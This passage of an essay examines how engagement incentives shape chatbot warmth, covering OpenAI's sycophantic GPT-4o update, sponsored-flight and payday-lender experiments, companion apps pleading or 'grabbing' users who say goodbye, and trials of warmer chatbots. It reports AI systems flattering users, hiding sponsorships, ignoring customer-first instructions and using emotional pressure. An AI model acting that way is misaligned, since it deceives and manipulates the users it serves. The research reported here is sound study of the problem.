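OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tested candidate versions by hand in what the company called a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH to all users anyway on Friday, 25 April.

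Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, cites a more worrying case, in which a user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. A friend who cared would have been alarmed, but ChatGPT gave a caring-sounding reply: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

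By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed ChatGPT's instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March. The restoration took about a day. GG was also too flattering, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

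In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. In a longer post-mortem published on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including one to ChatGPT's use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering people, the resulting model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions.

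OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests and the A/B results looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The company's account and the employees' agree on the main points but differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources describe a channel devoted to sycophancy before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the difference affects how far OpenAI can call the outcome a surprise. According to Georgetown Law, outsiders could not tell as of July 2025 who had approved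 the release or what the company knew beforehand.

The thumbs-up signal helped to shape HH, and the return rate then helped to select it. Nobody in either account asked for a chatbot that clings or flatters, and OpenAI's written rules for its models prohibited sycophancy. (A later section discusses whether an influence can be manipulative when nobody intended it.) ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, so longer conversations brought in no advertising income. But OpenAI was under pressure to justify its valuation to investors, which meant getting more people to use and pay for the product.

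OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and that it watches whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are weaker evidence of usefulness for a chatbot than for a calculator or a map, because people also come back for flattery. HH did well on this measure while failing by OpenAI's own standards. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that the problem is general. It found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and it argues that developers have little incentive to curb this behavior because it drives engagement.

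After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

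A company could meet a target of 5% more daily users with better answers or a faster app, without making the chatbot clingier. But the HH version had won its A/B test on much the same measure six months earlier, so staff trying to meet the target had to rely on the new safeguards to catch another version like it.

### Instructions the user does not see

An operator can also steer a model without retraining it, by writing a system prompt. This text is placed before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and sets out what role the model should play and what it should favour. It is easy to change. OpenAI used the system prompt for its emergency repair of GPT-4o. The prompt may also have contributed to the original fault, since an OpenAI model designer wrote that HH had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

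Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's instructions from before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. The earlier instructions were to "match the user's vibe", and the later ones were to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that such wording could solve the problem. He warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious.

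Some operators instruct their chatbots to act emotionally attached to the user. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered paying subscribers of its Grok chatbot an animated girlfriend called Ani, whom its instructions described as "codependent", according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. The instructions for another character, a conspiracy theorist, end with "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate", as quoted in 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. A chatbot following an instruction like this would invite the user to continue in almost any reply, including a reply to a user who says she can't sleep.

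Users notice the result without knowing the cause. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) draws on accounts from people who use chatbots for emotional support, one of whom complained that the system "won't let you have the last word". An instruction like Grok's or training on conversation length could explain this behavior. The paper treats warmth as a deliberate design choice, but a user trying to end a conversation cannot tell whether anyone chose the particular question the chatbot asks.

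An instruction can also lead a chatbot to use emotional pressure that the instruction doesn't ask for. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in multi-turn conversations, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 different system prompts. When the prompt set a goal of pushing the user towards some outcome, the model's score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. An operator that asked only for more upgrades might therefore get a chatbot that uses emotional pressure to sell them. *CogManip* also finds that prompts stressing compliance tended to reduce the most harmful tactics.

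The most detailed evidence on commercial instructions comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. A user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. The researchers varied whether the user seemed well off and whether the model reasoned before answering, and ran 100 trials of each combination.

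Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The difference was much larger in some models. Wu and colleagues report a difference of 47 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro in one place and 57 in another.

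To see what drove the choice, they told the models how much money the user had and what commission the company would earn, and fitted this equation to the results:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β is its weight on what the extra cost means to this user, and γ is its weight on the company's commission. Most models had a strong general leaning and responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission.

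A replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), *Just Ask for a Table*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 percentage points. The model favoured the sponsor because of a mild instruction, almost regardless of what the company stood to gain, whereas a human salesman pushes harder when he earns more from the sale.

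Some models also did not follow instructions to put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%, well above its usual rate. In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular non-sponsoring airline. Models that suggested a sponsored alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, though they seldom hid the price and never misstated a fact about the flights.

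Maier and colleagues tested whether users could reduce sponsored recommendations by adding a short request to their message. They repeated the flight test on twelve models, ten of them open models from outside the original study. The most effective request asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the open models and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models. The rate without the request ranged from 47% to 71% for the same set of replies, depending on which model classified them, but the request worked under every classifier.

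It worked partly because it told the model how to choose. Asking for loyalty worked less well. When the user asked the chatbot to act as her independent travel adviser, the open models still recommended the sponsor 20% of the time on average, and two of them did so as often as before. Stating a rule is therefore little help to the woman at 1 a.m., who has no prices to put in a table. She could write "tell me what to do tonight and don't ask me to stay", but nobody has tested whether that would help, and she would have to suspect the problem first.

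Her situation is closer to that in another of these experiments, where a user described financial distress and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. In Maier and colleagues' version, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the ten open models in 958 of 1,000. The team counted these promotions with a keyword search, which a manual check suggested was rarely wrong. Wu and colleagues had found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1. The user's distress did not stop the models from selling in these trials, and a chatbot in case C would have to do much the same.

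Both studies measured which product a model recommended, and neither counted expressions of worry. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and comes closer to testing emotional language. The researchers gave 26 models, four of them released in September 2026, 969 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT or that the researchers had adapted from such messages. They checked whether the replies broke design rules that forbid a chatbot to present itself as having emotions, to flatter, to offer itself as a replacement for human company, or to use "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

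Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, the highest rate of any model. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest rate, at 13.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6%. Across all the models, chatbots flattered the user in 54% of the checks for flattery and offered themselves in place of human company in 63% of the checks for that behavior. Violations were more common in longer conversations. These rates overstate how often such replies occur in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had led older models to break the rules. Still, Grok's improvement shows that a developer can change this behavior quickly.

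Huang and colleagues tested how models behave by default, without commercial instructions, so a low rate for Grok-4.7 is little evidence of what it would write if given a prompt like Ani's. They also counted any emotional reaction to the user as a violation, so "I'm worried about you" would count as one both in case A, where the chatbot tells the woman to ring a friend, and in case B, where it asks her to stay. A better test for this question would give a current model the same distressed messages with and without a sales target in the system prompt, then record how often it expresses worry and what it asks for next.

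### Scripted and unprompted messages

With scripted messages, the company decides in advance when the chatbot will speak. When a program detects an event, such as a long session, a word associated with suicide or several days without a visit, it sends a fixed text or has the model write one. OpenAI's reminders to take a break work this way, as does the crisis message in case D, so the method can serve the user's interests as easily as the company's. Companion apps can also use it to send an emotional plea when someone says goodbye.

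A company's commercial goals are clearest in the messages its chatbot sends to start a conversation. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to write to users first, in a project known to the contractor Alignerr as "Project Omni". SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) says the chatbots would do this on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the contractor's guidelines said the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

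The guidelines included a sample message from a film-loving character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character hoped the user was having a harmonious day and went on, "I wanted to check in and see if you've discovered any new favorite soundtracks". The message is friendly and harmless, and "I wanted to check in" is how people open a message to a friend who has been having a hard time.

Meta was still testing the feature and had set limits on it. A chatbot could write first only to someone who had already started a conversation with it, and it had to stop if the person ignored the message. It also had to keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them. If a woman had told such a chatbot about her sleepless nights, the rules as Engadget describes them would let it write a few days later to ask whether she was sleeping any better, because she had raised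 the subject herself. A friend might send the same message, but the chatbot would be following guidelines that list user retention among the reasons for sending it.

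## Is warmth that keeps users coming back also good for them?

The guidelines for Meta's unprompted messages listed value for users alongside retention, and OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Both companies assume that people come back to what helps them. If they are right, an operator that tunes its chatbot's expressions of concern to raise retention will also help its users, whatever its motives.

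For many services, repeat business is reasonable evidence that customers benefit, since people stop calling a plumber who leaves the tap dripping. It is weaker evidence for a chatbot, whose effects are harder to judge. A lonely woman who spends a month of evenings talking to one can't compare it with the month she would otherwise have had.

An operator chooses between versions of a chatbot, so the assumption holds only if the version that brings more people back also leaves people better off. Figures on which users come back most cannot settle this, because the heaviest users may have been unhappy before they started. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) traced which other Reddit forums shared members with forums about companion apps. Of the links it found, 41% led to mental-health communities and 25% to communities about human relationships. To tell whether companion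 apps make people lonely or lonely people seek them out, researchers have to assign people at random to different chatbots, or to none.

### Pleas at the moment of leaving

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors searched three collections of chats for phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. So the most absorbed users tend to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to respond.

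To test how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the team had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges of small talk, and two team members classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies used at least one of six emotional tactics to keep the user talking, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which offers wellbeing support, used these tactics.

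About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer to a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot described physically restraining the user, and a few ignored the goodbye. The conversations had lasted only four exchanges, so the apps were not responding to a long attachment.

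The team then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or with a line from the real apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and they didn't know the team would pay them extra for staying. In a separate study, 1,137 people read the same five lines, or a plain reply, in an exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

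| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
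| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The team asked participants afterwards about anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment, and tested which of these explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, perhaps because people sent an angry reply and then left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Because participants rated their feelings afterwards, the team could not prove that the feelings came first, but a repeat experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence. In that experiment, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and made no difference to how much people expected to enjoy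 continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

The team also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again. Most of these people were trying to leave without being rude. In 75% of the conversations the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person answered "You have been more than enough" after the chatbot pleaded that it feared being alone.

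Every tactic increased the time people stayed, but an operator that wants renewals should avoid pleading and restraint, because readers were far more inclined to quit an app that used them. To that extent, the operator's interest in retention protects users. It doesn't protect them from the curiosity hook, which held people longest without changing their intention to quit, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the plain reply. The abstract of an April 2026 talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that curiosity was less effective at keeping people when they perceived a manipulative intent, so suspicion may be a partial defence.

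These readers judged one exchange with an app they didn't use. Someone attached to a companion might forgive a clingy message, or even like it. Users also lost little time, about 80 seconds with the most effective tactic, and the team did not measure whether this left anyone worse off.

The lines also differ from expressions of concern. In them, the chatbot pleads its own need or teases the user, whereas the reply in case B appeals to the woman's own good. Such an appeal might hold people longer than neediness does and anger them less, but the experiments did not include it. The audit also cannot show that anyone at the five companies wanted the lines it found. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether they came from training, instructions or patterns the models picked up incidentally.

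Flourish is the only companion app in the study that produced no such lines. A public benefit corporation runs it, and it sold no premium extras at the time, but one app isn't enough to show which of its differences from the others mattered. Zero in 200 replies is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reporting a trial of Flourish in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, declare that De Freitas, a co-author, advises the company and holds shares in it. The declaration does not give the date he acquired the shares. The main text of the farewell paper lists Harvard Business School as a funder but does not disclose any such interest. An investor in Flourish gains when its rivals look bad, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the audit. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the experiments with Jessie.

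### A month with a warmer chatbot

A single plea at the end of a chat says little about what warmth does over weeks. The best evidence on that comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding more or less of that direction works like a dial:

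h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model as it processes the conversation, v is the direction, and λ is the setting of the dial. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and acts as though it is invested in her. At −1 it is formal and impersonal. The team preferred this method to written instructions partly because the chatbot kept the same manner even when simulated users asked it to change.

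In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five settings between −1 and +1, and to either personal and emotional topics or debates about UK policy. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warmer settings compared with cooler ones |
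|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | no clear difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference |

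The points are on 100-point scales. Emotional health combines measures of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health covers loneliness and social connection. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.

The warm chatbots lost their lead because people tired of them and slowly took to the cool ones. Sadness at the end of each week grew in all groups, a little faster with warmer settings. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also came to feel less understood, and this feeling declined fastest with the warmer chatbots. Growing attachment need not be a bad sign, since the thrill also fades in good friendships, but good friends usually come to feel better understood. People felt slightly happier right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cool one, though this benefit shrank over the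 month.

Warmth made people want more AI companionship but had no measurable effect, good or bad, on their emotional health. This null result is unusually clear. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would very probably have detected even a modest benefit.

People who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and they were keener on AI companionship afterwards. They also finished with worse emotional health, though the difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations). Higher demand therefore went with slightly lower welfare. Kirk and colleagues suspect that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent better, rather than harming them. They base this on a comparison with the single-session trial, to which they had not randomly assigned people. The longer trial also had people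 discuss personal matters every weekday, whether or not anything was troubling them, which few would choose to do.

The team paid people to come back, so the trial's only measure of retention is what they said they would do later. Dropout did not differ between the settings. Ten minutes a day is also far less than the two hours Character.AI reported for its average user. The warmth also included jokes and invented life stories, so the trial does not show how much the expressions of concern contributed.

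Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about 0.5, and people found the warmest version too much. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at 0.28, with warmth increasing from year to year. This suggests how a company could misread its own tests. If it relied on users' first impressions, it would have kept increasing warmth towards the setting at which people became most attached. Kirk and colleagues also cite INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark of companion-like behaviour by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, as evidence that general assistants often reinforce the relationship when they could set a boundary.

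### Relief that does not build up

Lonely people often feel better after talking to an AI companion. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reviews experiments in which he and colleagues found that a session relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. Feeling heard helped most. Over a week of daily sessions, each one brought relief, but the relief didn't accumulate.

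A lonely user who returns to a chatbot every evening may have good reason to do so. Her visits are fair evidence that each conversation helps for a while, but they are poor evidence that she will be less lonely in a few months. Similarly, someone with a bad back may have good reason to take a painkiller every day, and steady sales suggest that the pills relieve pain, but not that anyone's back is healing.

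Whether a chatbot helps its users also depends a lot on what it replaces. In an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues that De Freitas reviews, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion chatbot. He objects that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. In another trial, 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the games had proved more habit-forming.

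Such averages could hide rare but very large benefits. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey cannot show what would have happened to them without the app. But if even a few of them are right, an average showing no change in wellbeing is a poor summary of the app's effects.

People's grief at losing a chatbot is harder to interpret. De Freitas and colleagues studied Reddit posts written after Replika removed erotic roleplay and after OpenAI replaced its older model with GPT-5. Sadness and signs of poor mental health increased after both changes, especially among people who had described the chatbot as a partner. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology the researchers asked about, though less than a pet. These findings show that the loss hurt, and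 a company that makes its chatbot less warm for users' own good should take that hurt into account. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbot had been doing users good, because people can also grieve for a bad relationship.

The Flourish trial offers better evidence of a lasting benefit. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 American students to either get access to the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. Those with the app reported more positive feelings, a stronger sense of belonging and a larger drop in loneliness. The effects were small, and depression, anxiety and stress showed no clear change. Students on the waiting list knew they did not have the app, so some of the difference may come from expectations or from having something to do.

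Flourish also works differently from most companion apps. Its chatbot suggests activities away from the screen, such as paying someone a compliment or having a proper conversation with a friend, and students used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. It still tries to bring people back with badges, a streak counter and optional daily reminders. The trial therefore supports a limited version of the companies' assumption, that an app can seek return visits and do some good, at least when it uses those visits to encourage people to interact with each other.

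### What happens when people stop

Most of these trials compare one activity with another. To find out whether a chatbot leaves its existing users better off, researchers have to look at what happens without it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, covering 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned participants different kinds of conversation and measured outcomes including loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. De Freitas counts this among the strongest studies to raise the concern that AI companions replace human company. But he points out that it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether a month with ChatGPT is better or worse than a month without.

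In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw others in person more often. Some said they had taken their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead. Mood and general wellbeing did not change. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations.

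Warmth can hardly explain much of this, since 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. An assistant with no warmth might have the same effect, because it would also save people from asking a colleague. The finding most relevant to retention is that the break from ChatGPT reduced loneliness most among people who had held their accounts longest. The time they spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference.

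That is one subgroup result from a trial in which everyone knew whether they were abstaining. The participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone who keeps coming back must be benefiting.

The longest study of companion users points the same way but is weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still using the chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters reported lower wellbeing, and the link ran mainly through spending less time with people face to face. But the study measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so a bad year might have led someone both to see fewer friends and to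 turn to the app. How people used the app at the start had no direct link with their wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links were very small.

Zhang and colleagues also found that intensive users at the first survey were more likely to be on the app a year later, while people who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone else. This suggests that users stay more out of habit than for companionship.

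### Who is better off for coming back

Return visits are most informative about whether a chatbot is good for its users when those users can check the result themselves. Someone who asks for a letter can see whether it is any good and will go elsewhere if it isn't, though even she may not notice that she has stopped asking a colleague for help. When people come for comfort, their return shows little more than that they felt comforted, at least for the evening.

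Isolated people have the most to gain from a chatbot's warmth and perhaps the most to lose. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which always-available companions eased the loneliness of isolated users, while heavy and dependent use made loneliness worse, particularly among people with little human support. These two groups largely overlap. For a woman who writes at 1 a.m. because nobody else is awake, a worried reply may be the best support available that night, but it becomes a problem if she stops ringing the friend who would have answered at nine.

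De Freitas suspects that a chatbot adds to the risk when it seems to need the user. He argues that a companion that seems distressed appeals to the user's wish to look after others as well as her wish for comfort, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. He expects this to affect adolescents, and older people who have lost family or pets, more than others. His own experiment gives the idea little support so far, because guilt did not explain why people stayed, and the neediest of the five lines kept them for the shortest time. But those participants had known the chatbot, Jessie, for only 15 minutes, and he predicts a stronger effect on users who are already attached.

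Kirk and colleagues offer the best estimate of how many people might come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. They tracked how much each person in the four-week trial liked the chatbot and how sad each was when the week's conversations ended. Both measures rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked it less over time but grew sadder to stop, which the team regards as an early sign of dependency.

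They then worked out how many people would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cool one for one more person to show this last pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the warm chatbot − risk with the cool one)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot, one more showed the pattern, an increase in risk of about four percentage points. It was one more for every 11 when the team compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed policy debates with a cool one. If a company made a similar change for a million users, 43,000 to 91,000 more of them would show the pattern. "Harm" is a strong word for this, because the team sorted people only by whether their ratings rose or fell, so a small change counts as much as a large one. None of these people had a diagnosis of addiction.

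The 45% and the 23% might look identical in a company's figures, since both groups have reasons to keep coming back. Kirk and colleagues told them apart by repeating a few short questions over four weeks. An operator could ask its own users the same questions, but it would have to continue past the first few days, when nearly everything about a warm chatbot looks good.

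## When is a carer's financial interest a conflict of interest?

An operator that asked its users such questions for a month might learn that its chatbot's warmth was making some of them dependent. It would then have to decide whether to make the chatbot less warm, knowing that it could lose subscribers by doing so. Doctors and trustees also face decisions in which doing right by someone may cost them money, and this is usually called a conflict of interest.

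### Two definitions

The philosopher Michael Davis proposed an influential definition of conflict of interest in 1982, which Valsan (2016) quotes in full in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest, and Proper Exercise of Judgment*. Someone has a conflict of interest if his relationship with another person requires him to exercise judgment in that person's service and he has an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. Davis gives the example of refereeing his son's soccer game. He might go easy on the boy, be too hard on him in an effort to be fair, or get every call right. He cannot tell which, and nobody can rely on his calls as they could on those of an equally competent stranger.

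Davis uses "judgment" to mean deciding something that no rule settles. A critic needs judgment to say how good a play is, but a bank president doesn't need it to know that she shouldn't embezzle the bank's money. If she does it anyway, her problem is theft rather than a conflict of interest. Opposed interests alone don't create a conflict of interest either. Two people haggling over a used car want opposite things, but neither has the job of judging on the other's behalf.

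In a 1993 article for doctors, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's health, from secondary interests, such as the doctor's income. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), which builds on his work, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions. Secondary interests such as making money, gaining recognition and helping friends are legitimate, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts people more.

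Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, finds that a clear definition of conflict of interest "remains elusive" and offers a broader version of Davis's. For chatbots, it matters that Davis requires judgment, whereas the National Academies' definition also covers actions. In case D, a program detects signs of trouble and sends the woman a fixed text, which takes no judgment at the moment of sending. On Davis's account, the conflict would have to lie earlier, when somebody at the company chose the trigger and the wording.

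On both accounts, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it has biased anyone. The National Academies treat actual bias as a separate problem. Once a gift has distorted a doctor's prescribing, the offence is malpractice or taking a kickback, which calls for different procedures. So an operator that profits from its users' attachment can have a conflict of interest without exploiting anyone, and it cannot rebut the charge by citing its good intentions.

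Good intentions are also weak protection against bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which people's judgments shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. A product manager whose bonus depends on daily users could likewise sincerely conclude that people come back because the chatbot helps them.

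Trying to correct for a bias doesn't remove the problem. In *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, Davis makes this point about an engineer who sits on a committee that awards research grants while applying for one himself. He may judge rival proposals too harshly, or overcorrect and judge them too kindly. Davis writes, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve". A company worried about its chatbot seeming clingy could likewise make it cold to someone who needed a kind word.

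Valsan adds that outsiders can't measure the damage by examining the decision itself, because where judgment is needed there is no single right answer to compare it with. This is less true of a chatbot, because researchers can run the same conversation hundreds of times under different instructions, as Wu and colleagues did with their booking assistant, and count how often the answer changes. Nobody can repeat a surgeon's consultation that way, with and without a share in the company that makes the implant. But people make the decisions that shape the chatbot, such as which version to release, only once, so those decisions are as hard to check as the surgeon's.

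### How serious a conflict can be

The National Academies judge the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to have undue influence and how much harm that could do. They suggest six questions for assessing this. The rough answers below are for a self-employed therapist and for a companion app that charges a flat monthly fee.

| Question | Therapist paid by the session | Companion app |
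|---|---|---|
| How much is the secondary interest worth? | One client's fees, a noticeable part of her income | A few dollars per user, across all users |
| How long and close is the relationship? | An hour a week, often for months | Sometimes hours a day, with no planned end |
| How much discretion is there? | Wide, within professional standards | Wide, over wording, timing and what to remember |
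| How important is the primary interest? | The client's mental health | Often the same, for users who confide |
| How many people would a biased decision affect? | Her own clients | Everyone using that version |
| Who holds the decision-maker to account? | A regulator, and sometimes a supervisor | Mostly the company itself, short of a lawsuit |

The therapist has far more to gain from any one person than a chatbot's operator does, but the operator's choices affect all its users at once. In the invented example of the flat subscription, a worried message was worth about $4 in future fees, which on its own is unlikely to tempt anyone. If the operator has a million subscribers and a warmer version of the chatbot has the same effect on each, choosing that version is worth $4 million. The National Academies suggest measuring a secondary interest against the typical income of the people concerned,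 and by that standard renewals matter a great deal to a company that depends on subscriptions. An operator that sells messages one at a time has an even more severe conflict, because it has more to gain from keeping the woman awake.

### Trusted adviser or seller?

All of this assumes that the operator has a role like a therapist's, but it may only be selling software. A publisher of sad novels profits when lonely people spend their evenings reading, and nobody accuses it of a conflict of interest, because readers never asked it to judge what was good for them. On this view, the woman at 1 a.m. has bought a program that produces fitting text, and what she does with the text is up to her.

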